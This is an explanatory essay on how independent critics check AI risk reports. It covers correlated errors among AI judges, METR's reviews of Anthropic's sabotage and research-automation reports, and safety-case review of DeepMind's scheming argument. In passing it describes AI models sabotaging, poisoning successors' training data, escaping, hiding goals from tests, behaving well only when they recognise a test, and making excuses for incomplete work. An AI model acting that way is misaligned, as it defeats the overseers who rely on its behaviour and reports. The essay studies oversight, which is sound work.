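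Later results are mixed. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (2001), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-Experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-Based Reading of Code Documents*, studied 60 developers at Bosch Telecom. Teams that used perspectives found more distinct defects in code than teams that used checklists, and spent less effort per defect. But Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, tested whether the three roles find different defects. They assigned ten graduate students to each role, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which ones. Their simulations suggested that 30 people were enough to reveal fairly small differences.

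So perspective-based reading may work, where it works, mostly because writing a test or a design makes people read more carefully. If so, telling a security specialist to think like a governance specialist, or asking one AI model to play several experts, is less likely to produce a governance critique. This explanation applies less to real specialists, because a student who has been a "tester" for an afternoon doesn't have a tester's experience, and a governance critic may have interviewed caseworkers whom the security team has never met.

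The way a critic reads can change which errors they find. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of AI models that judge the work of AI research agents, found that judging one step or passage at a time was better for local faults, such as omitted evidence. Judging the whole response was better for faults that depend on context, such as work that had drifted off topic.

The best evidence about real specialists comes from a Spanish medical journal. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) analysed 115 papers, each with two clinical reviewers. About half, chosen at random, also went to a statistician. Two raters who didn't know which papers had gone to a statistician scored every paper before and after review, on a scale from 36 to 180. Papers reviewed by a statistician improved by 5.5 points more than the others (95% confidence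 interval 4.3 to 6.7), roughly doubling the usual gain. The largest effects were on quantitative methods, clear reporting and study design, much as one would expect if statisticians notice problems that clinicians miss.

However, those papers had three reviewers and the others had two. A third clinician might have produced some of the same improvement, and the trial had no group to test that. The gains were concentrated in methods, so an extra reviewer is unlikely to explain all of them. The improvement was also modest, at less than a third of the standard deviation in the papers' initial scores, and the scores reflect how well the papers reported their research rather than how many errors the reviewers found. Still, this trial is better evidence for using a critic from another field than the experiments with assigned roles are.

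### Facts that only one person knows

Hiring people who know different things helps only if they tell each other what they know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president. When every student saw all the information, more than four in five groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided up the information so that each student saw only some of the best candidate's good points. The members could still have identified the best candidate by pooling what they knew, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose that candidate. They talked mostly about what everyone already knew, and about whatever supported the candidate they already preferred.

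Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when people can find the best option only by combining their facts. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) collected 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that brought up more of the facts known to only one member made better decisions.

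The benefits agent from the earlier example is also a case of a hidden profile, because only the governance specialist knows about the missing appeal and only the security team knows what the team's three successful attacks did. In a meeting, they might easily spend an hour on the 1.5% success rate, which everyone has read. The missing appeal is more likely to be mentioned if there is a critique written before the meeting.

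The comparison is limited because students in these experiments often don't realise that they alone know something, whereas specialists usually have some idea of what their colleagues don't know. But specialists can also be so used to a fact that they forget others don't know it.

Voting can discard what a lone critic knows even more completely than discussion does. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven AI models vote on whether pieces of code were correct, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running some of the code's tests. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.2 percentage points on decisions where the models had split 4–3. The other decisions, which included 370 of the panel's 569 errors, didn't change because one vote can't overturn a majority of 5–2 or more. Yet the test result alone was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the panel. In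 a critique, one person with a failed test can raise an objection without three others having to agree.

### How far AI models share errors

A client could also ask several AI models to review a report, which would cost far less than hiring several specialists. But most of the evidence suggests that even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they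 came from different companies. This is a problem when one model marks another's work, because it will accept wrong answers that it would have given itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for how often accurate models agree by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. In its simplest form, their measure divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so two such models that agreed on 91% of questions would score (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

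One study found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes to their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). A client who has a different model review an AI-written report may therefore still get a lenient review if the two models are similar.

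At Apple, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven companies looked at 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The effective number of judges is

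k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where k is the actual number and ρ is now the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that gives about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take it above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independent judges would have been expected to do that less than once. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

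Some of those pairs are ambiguous, so "wrong" sometimes means only that the models disagreed with most people. Kohli also estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as the models, but that comparison slightly favors the people, because their own majority set the standard and a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. The result for the models doesn't depend on this, because the panel of models was worth only two independent judges on another test with fixed answers.

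Kohli's panel included models as old as GPT-4o, but newer models' errors don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The models were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, another has about a 60% chance of being wrong on the same question, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

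The correlation between these leading models and small open-weight models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone. Weak judges can be independent just because they make many mistakes of their own. They may be more useful as critics than as voters, since a critic only needs to be right about the error everyone else missed, as long as someone can easily check the objection.

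A different kind of AI system may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models made nearly all the same confident errors as Jev, a decision model used for the same scoring tasks.

*C2-Faith* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Three models looked for errors that researchers had planted in chains of reasoning, and the errors they missed overlapped little. The paper suggests that combining the models could catch more than 98% of the planted errors. But one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, also objected to 29.6% of the chains that had no planted error. A critic that objects to nearly everything will miss few errors, so it will rarely miss the same ones as other critics, but its objections will rarely be much help.

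The information a model is given may matter more than which model it is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared AI judges that had the relevant source document with judges that didn't. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on faulty and sound material, so guessing scores 0.5. Judges without the document scored at most 0.587, while those with it scored at least 0.775. A client using AI critics would probably be more likely to get different objections by giving one critic the attack logs and another the appeal procedures than by buying models from two companies.

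### What outsiders get wrong

An outsider can miss a technical fault because they don't know enough to see it. The governance critic of the benefits agent might never ask what happens if an attacker tries 46 times. Outsiders can also object to sound methods. The same critic might complain that the security team took a shortcut by attacking a copy of the database instead of the real one, but attacking real claimants' records would be reckless, and a faithful copy gives the same result.

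*Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* points out that medical journal reviewers miss deficiencies in how papers report their methods and sometimes suggest inappropriate revisions. An author who follows bad advice can make the report worse.

Precise questions can make up for some inexperience. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared junior researchers, who used an online tool that listed what a trial report should contain, with the journals' usual reviewers. Of the 1,071 items checked across 119 manuscripts, 421 were inadequate. The junior researchers caught 84% of the inadequate items and the usual reviewers caught 19%, but the juniors also objected to 37% of the adequate items, compared with 20% for the usual reviewers. The juniors therefore made about 352 correct objections and 241 false ones, so two in five of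 their objections were false. The usual reviewers made about 80 correct objections and 131 false ones. The comparison favours the juniors, because the tool asked them about every item while the usual reviewers could comment on whatever they liked.

An outsider can be worth hiring even if they find fewer errors alone than an insider would. In the earlier example of a report with 50 technical and 50 governance errors, a second security critic would bring the total found to 60. A governance critic who caught only 10% of the technical errors and 45% of the governance errors would also bring it to 60, despite finding about 28 errors alone compared with the security critic's 40. But if the governance critic raised fifteen more false objections than the second security critic, the security critic would be the better choice, unless the governance errors were much more serious.

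*The present and future of peer review* notes that it is also difficult to find one person who can judge every part of a scientific manuscript, and the same is true of other complicated work. For a high-stakes security report, the client should want one critic who could have run the attacks and another who knows what would happen to claimants if an attack succeeded. The second critic can raise doubts about the technical work as questions. The security team can answer "Why did you use a copy of the database?" in a minute, and the question is valuable if the copy turns out to have had the approval step switched off.

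## Checking a report's claims against its evidence

A critic can start by checking whether the evidence supports each of a report's claims. METR has published at least five such reviews since October 2025, all of risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reviews are probably the best public record of one assessor checking another, because METR lists its objections, grades them and often explains what happened to them. METR's researchers work in much the same field as the people who write the reports, so the reviews are better evidence about how to check claims than about what an outsider would add.

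### Claims, ratings and grades

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report examines eight ways this could happen, such as the model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also makes four general claims that, if true, would make all eight less likely. One is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

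METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) breaks this argument into 15 claims and rates each on three criteria. "Adequacy of information" is whether Anthropic's report explains its evidence clearly, without gaps that a little more information could fill. "Analytical rigour" is whether the reasoning supports the claim. "Agreement" is whether METR believes the claim, given evidence from any source. Here are four of the 15.

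| Claim, shortened | Information | Rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions is very low | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |
| Poisoning future models' training data adds little to the risk | Sufficient | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| Escaping and operating independently adds little to the risk | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
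| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests | Sufficient | Significant issues | Uncertain |

In the first row, METR agreed with the conclusion even though it found significant issues with the reasoning, partly because of evidence from outside the report. By March the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents, and METR would otherwise have been less confident. If METR had published only its verdict, readers would probably have assumed that Anthropic had proved its case.

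Each objection also gets a grade. A minor objection is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant one introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the key conclusion, and a critical one would probably affect that conclusion. The March review ended with six significant objections, nine minor ones and no critical ones.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which followed in May, is about a different argument, Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The final version of the review has four significant objections, three minor ones and, again, no critical ones.

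That offers little reassurance, because in the same review METR calls the report's evidence inadequate to establish its conclusion. With only the report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, asked for much more information and, without good answers, graded some of the objections critical. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

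So the same fault in an unchanged report can be graded critical when a model comes out and only significant three months later. That is reasonable for readers who want to know how dangerous the model is now. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to release a model, who has no public use to look back on yet. A client could address this by asking for two grades for each objection, one based only on the evidence in the report and one based on everything the critic knows.

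### Questions to the author

METR couldn't have settled many of its objections just by reading the report. For the March review, METR asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points, and they discussed them in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the draft.

One of the questions was about training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan them for any that might reward seeking power, and METR thought the report gave too little information about the results. Anthropic then shared more, including that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments. Employees had done a basic check of those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR lowered its objection from significant to minor. It also recommended using several different models for such scans, which is sensible, although models from different companies make many of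 the same mistakes.

In another answer, Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments had methodological problems, and that the model would probably do worse than reported at the potentially dangerous skill they tested. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill. But finding one error in a report is usually a reason to expect a few more, and METR also became slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

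For the first review, METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. For instance, it asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce one of the abilities under assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the list but not Anthropic's answers, which are confidential.

In one exchange about this list, METR asked how much Anthropic's training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the reasoning is weaker evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A critic with only the report could not have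 found this, because Anthropic itself had been mistaken.

METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether they would give the same ones. This is a good way to test an author's account, but METR completed only one interview before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

When objections are settled in private, readers can't check the result. In March, one of METR's objections concerned Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. METR wanted to know why. Anthropic explained privately and METR dropped the objection, but the public still doesn't know the reason. METR does mark these objections as resolved by private correspondence, so readers know which resolutions they have to take on trust.

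### The survey of 16 employees

The best-documented error in these reports concerns a staff survey. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer establish an upper limit on its abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. It reported that none of them believed this.

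According to the model's system card, three of them had at first said it was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

In its March review, METR objected that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result. METR wrote that all five people had changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up, and that they might have felt pressure to do so. It rated the objection minor and said it couldn't tell how much this mattered without a more detailed description of the follow-up.

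For the next review, Anthropic supplied the survey questions and details of the follow-up. It also told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted them among those who thought the threshold had not been met. In the original version of the review, which METR (2026) summarises on its website, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and this time it graded the objection as significant. METR suggested saying instead that one participant didn't directly answer, and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

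METR's statement in March that all five had changed their answers was therefore wrong. METR had presumably relied on Anthropic's account, but a reader of the March review could easily have thought that both organisations had checked the fact. METR did both reviews, so it probably caught the error the second time because it had more evidence. Critics could prevent this kind of mistake by marking which facts they have verified and which they have accepted from the author.

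The May review found several other faults in the survey.

| Fault | METR's grade | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Correct the text |
| The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as under 50% | Significant | Add an option such as "under 1%", or accept any percentage |
| Employees may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Use other evidence too, such as measures of research progress |
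| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Follow up with everyone |
| The title and wording hinted at an expected answer | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Ask more people |
| The question specified "modest" improvements to the supporting software, but the report left out that word | Minor | Correct the text |

The miscount is the most embarrassing of these problems, but the 50% option weakened the evidence more. An employee who saw a 45% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague within three months would have ticked the same box as one who found the idea absurd. So even sixteen clear, honest answers of "unlikely" couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

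Following up with only some participants can also bias a survey, even if no one is pressured. Suppose two of the five participants who thought the model might be good enough had misread the question, and two of the other eleven would have joined them if they had understood it. Correcting all four mistakes would leave the count at five, but if Anthropic checks only with the original five, the count falls to three. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard to change their answers, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

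The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Employees read in the title and first sentence that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thinks it's fine to tell people the purpose of a survey, but not to tell them what the company expects.

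If the 16 people surveyed were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and none of them thought the model was good enough, it would still be plausible that up to about 17% of all the researchers did (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Before the follow-up, 31% of the sample had thought it was.

The other two significant objections in May were to the argument Anthropic built on the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that a model unable to automate AI research would also be unable to automate, say, dangerous biology. METR thought this was probably right but that Anthropic should have argued for it, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when AI could speed up research enormously while people still choose its direction.

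The omission mattered for later models. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good example of a critic noticing that an author has asked too narrow a question, though it doesn't prove that the risk from Opus 4.6 was higher than Anthropic thought.

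### What the revisions changed

METR received the first version of the sabotage report on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March, and METR updated its review the next day. It removed two significant objections and six minor ones, along with one that private correspondence had already resolved. Six of the eight significant objections and nine of the 15 minor ones remained.

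METR removed two significant objections. The first was about how a model might acquire dangerous goals. The February edition of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains that the central argument in the first version of Anthropic's report dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model gets rewards for doing tasks well. METR pointed out that the goals could also come from earlier stages. The second objection was that the report should have specified more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably in a testable form. In two of its minor objections, METR said only that Anthropic had asserted something without giving its reasoning.

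These repairs improved the report but barely changed METR's ratings. Only one of the 15 claims got a better rating, the claim that Anthropic's training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. METR's rating of the reasoning for that claim rose from "significant issues" to "sufficient", and its agreement went from "mostly agree" to "agree". METR had agreed with the overall conclusion from the start but still found significant issues with the reasoning behind it.

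Most of the significant objections that remained would have taken new experiments to answer. METR's main concern, which Anthropic could hardly have fixed in a week, was that the model had been tested in artificial scenarios it might recognise as tests, so its good behaviour there might be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Anthropic could, however, have addressed one of the remaining objections in only a few sentences. METR wanted it to say that its conclusion assumed no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. The new report left out this assumption, which the 2025 report had stated. Because METR had reviewed both, it could spot an omission that a new critic might well have missed.

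METR could drop an objection to the report without thinking better of the model. It objected that Opus 4.6 often seemed to make excuses in its reasoning for incomplete work, which cast doubt on one of Anthropic's statements about the model. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report, but still listed the behaviour in an appendix as an example of clear misalignment. Someone counting objections would see one fewer problem, although only the report had changed.

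METR published both reviews and recommends reading the one of the February version because it covers the report as METR originally received it (METR, 2026). That seems right, because if a company shows its critics a weak draft and publishes a strong final version, people who read only the final version will overestimate how reliable the company's first drafts are. That reliability may matter the next time the company has to make a decision before anyone has reviewed its work.

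The May review also has two versions. METR removed one significant objection and one minor one from the second because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing survey answer and restore the word "modest". Both changes were to the text, so the survey remained as weak as before. It would be clearer to mark such objections as "repair promised" until the new text is public.

### Two reviews of the 2025 pilot

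Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not completely negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report. One was by METR, and the other was by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes looking for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments.

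Comparing two critics' lists of errors in a report can help estimate how many errors both missed, but only if the lists are independent. These weren't, because METR received a draft of the internal review shortly after it began work in August 2025. The draft probably saved METR time and helped it ask better questions. Anthropic could have kept most of that benefit and still had a usable comparison by sending the draft after METR had submitted its first list of objections. The same problem applies to the Opus 4.6 report, since METR also saw a draft of that internal review in 2026.

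An earlier version of METR's pilot review had six significant objections and 17 minor ones, and the final version has three significant and nine minor. At least 11 of the original 23 must have been removed, and probably more, since some in the final version were new. Anthropic dealt with some of the original objections in conversation or in writing.

Several of METR's remaining objections show how evidence can be true without supporting the claim. For example, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, citing as one reason that people could easily trick it into breaking its rules. METR replied that how easily a model can be tricked has little to do with how reliably it does complex tasks.

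METR also objected to Anthropic's use of a test much like the seeded errors that medical journals use. Researchers had trained models to have particular bad behaviours, and auditors had found them. Anthropic offered this as evidence that it would notice if Opus 4 had dangerous goals. METR wasn't surprised that the auditors succeeded, since the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger. Anthropic needed to know whether it would catch rare or subtle ones, and the test revealed little about that. Anyone who tests critics with seeded errors could make the same mistake by choosing errors that are too easy to find.

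Bowman and colleagues largely agree with both reviews but don't endorse every concern in them, according to the LessWrong version of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report was much longer, at 186 pages. It raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims, several of them subdivided, and includes hedges such as "somewhat unlikely" in their wording. A critic can therefore object to claim 3.3, for example, without first working out what the author meant to argue.

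The section also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR had raised this as a significant objection in October 2025 and March 2026. Admitting a limitation is better than ignoring it, but it doesn't make the tests more informative.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

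This agreement is much less reassuring than it sounds. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, the argument for safety gets weaker as models become more capable. A decision-maker who read only "METR agrees that the risk is low" might approve the next model on the same grounds.

The withheld evidence also mattered more than in earlier reviews. In March, METR found that the redacted passages did not greatly influence its conclusions. In October, examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public report could have reasoned soundly and still been too optimistic about the monitoring.

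Their review was fairly light, because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much more to draw on, because Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data. For METR's companion study of AI progress at the company, Anthropic supplied data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, as of July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. An early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high, so METR could consistently agree with Anthropic about the risk and doubt that it was right about the threshold.

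### Who controls the review

Anthropic chose METR for these reviews, supplied most of the private evidence and had some control over what METR could publish.

| METR's review | Private evidence | Anthropic's control over publication | Changes before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers, one interview to check them | Review for confidential information | None |
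| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Redactions and a veto | METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less |
| May 2026, automated research | Survey questions, details of the follow-up, other internal evidence | Redactions and a veto | No redactions |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the report | Redactions and a veto | No redactions; small changes to wording and method |
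| November 2026, automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Redactions, which METR could disclose | Anthropic redacted non-public information |

There is no sign that Anthropic used the veto to suppress criticism. METR was free to tell people in the spring that a review was under way, so those people would have noticed if it had never appeared. It's harder to know whether the veto made METR more cautious about what it wrote. A critic who expects trouble over a sentence may leave it out, leaving nothing to redact. METR said in both spring reviews that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

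Anthropic has since moved in that direction. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. The article also reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Even without a veto, redactions can make a review hard to check. METR's companion study in November contained more detailed estimates of the acceleration than METR could publish. In the post reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they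 can't see.

METR has a sensible procedure for reviewing the redactions themselves. It looks at what kind of information Anthropic removed, whether the stated reason is accurate, whether the secrecy is worth the loss to the public, and whether the missing text matters to any of METR's objections. In March, METR thought all five redactions were justified on balance, but Anthropic had labelled one as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little harm.

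In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough for this kind of checking to work, arguing that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR itself has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. An accountant with similar ties might have to turn down an audit. However, METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although Scripps News notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

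All five of METR's reviews agree with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. We would expect this agreement if the risk really was low, but also if METR were reluctant to contradict people it knows. The detailed objections in the reviews are better evidence of METR's independence than the verdicts are, because a critic who only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

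A more basic limit is that METR knows AI research much better than other fields. In May, METR said it hadn't deeply investigated the claim that AI research is an early proxy for other kinds of research, because it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It didn't review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is, the gap made the company's rating of chemical and biological risk worse in retrospect. A biosecurity or security specialist who had asked for the classifier's logs might have found the gap sooner.

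## Challenging a report's scope and argument

A critic can accept every number in a report and still reject its conclusion. Nobody disputed that 3 of 200 attacks on the benefits agent succeeded, but the governance critic had good reason to dispute that this made the agent "low risk". To challenge a conclusion like that, a critic has to establish what the author is claiming, which decision the claim is meant to inform, which system it covers, and which assumptions each step of the argument depends on. Safety engineers have developed methods for this, and in April 2026 a team published the results of applying one to a safety case by Google DeepMind.

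### Safety cases and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top-level claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", splits it into narrower claims, and attaches evidence to the narrowest ones. The argument gives reasons to think that the narrower claims together establish the broader one.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument about AI. An inability argument is that the system can't cause the harm. A control argument is that it could, but safeguards would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that it could, but people can trust it not to. The critic needs to know which kind the author is making, because an inability argument calls for tests of the model and a control argument calls for tests of the safeguards.

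Authors tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusions. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists this confirmation bias as a weakness of current practice, along with arguing for a system's safety only after the fact and treating the safety case as paperwork. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) presents a method meant to counter this bias by searching systematically for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step in the argument if left unresolved.

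*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. For example, a report might claim that an agent's wrongful changes to claimants' records won't get through because a caseworker approves every change. A record of a caseworker approving a wrongful change would rebut this claim. Evidence that caseworkers see only the agent's own summary would undercut it, even if no wrongful change has ever got through.

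Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that a critic can attach a defeater, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here", to any step of an argument. Until someone has investigated the defeater, that step counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. If the defeater is right, the author has to change the argument and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is minor enough. If it is wrong, the argument stands, and the author can keep the exchange on record for the next person with the same doubt. One way to refute a defeater is to aim a second defeater at it. For example, the benefits office could show that caseworkers now see the claimant's original document beside the summary.

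Long arguments are easy to challenge because doubts about each part compound. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven necessary parts. Assuming the parts are independent, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each one to be 95% confident in the conclusion, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, they would be only 70% confident in the conclusion. They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% on judgements about the future. A determined critic can therefore find defeaters in almost any ambitious safety case, so a long list of them isn't very informative until someone works out which ones could change the decision.

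They recommend that the team building the case challenge it first, then colleagues who didn't work on it, then outsiders, with revisions after each round. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out. But a trial also has a judge, and without someone in that role, the client has two one-sided documents and nobody to decide between them.

### DeepMind's argument and its reviewers

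Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm in this way. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

As the reviewers describe it, DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. It would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, so that its overseers don't notice what it is doing, and have at least a basic awareness of itself and its surroundings, enough to exploit them. The second branch is that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities, based on its poor performance on five tests of stealth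 and eleven of situational awareness. If the first branch is right, lacking either ability is enough to make the model safe from scheming.

The six reviewers had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning. Each worked about one day a week for three months, which came to roughly four person-months for the group. Some had never worked on a safety case before. Bloomfield, however, helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review was a demonstration of the method rather than an independent test.

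They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Then they examined its scope, modelled the system, worked out how it could cause harm, weighed the evidence and built arguments against the conclusion. Two of them checked the logic of separate branches and then critiqued each other's work, so the larger critique included a smaller one in each direction. The paper doesn't report how many defeaters this exchange added or removed.

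### An unclear claim about an unclear system

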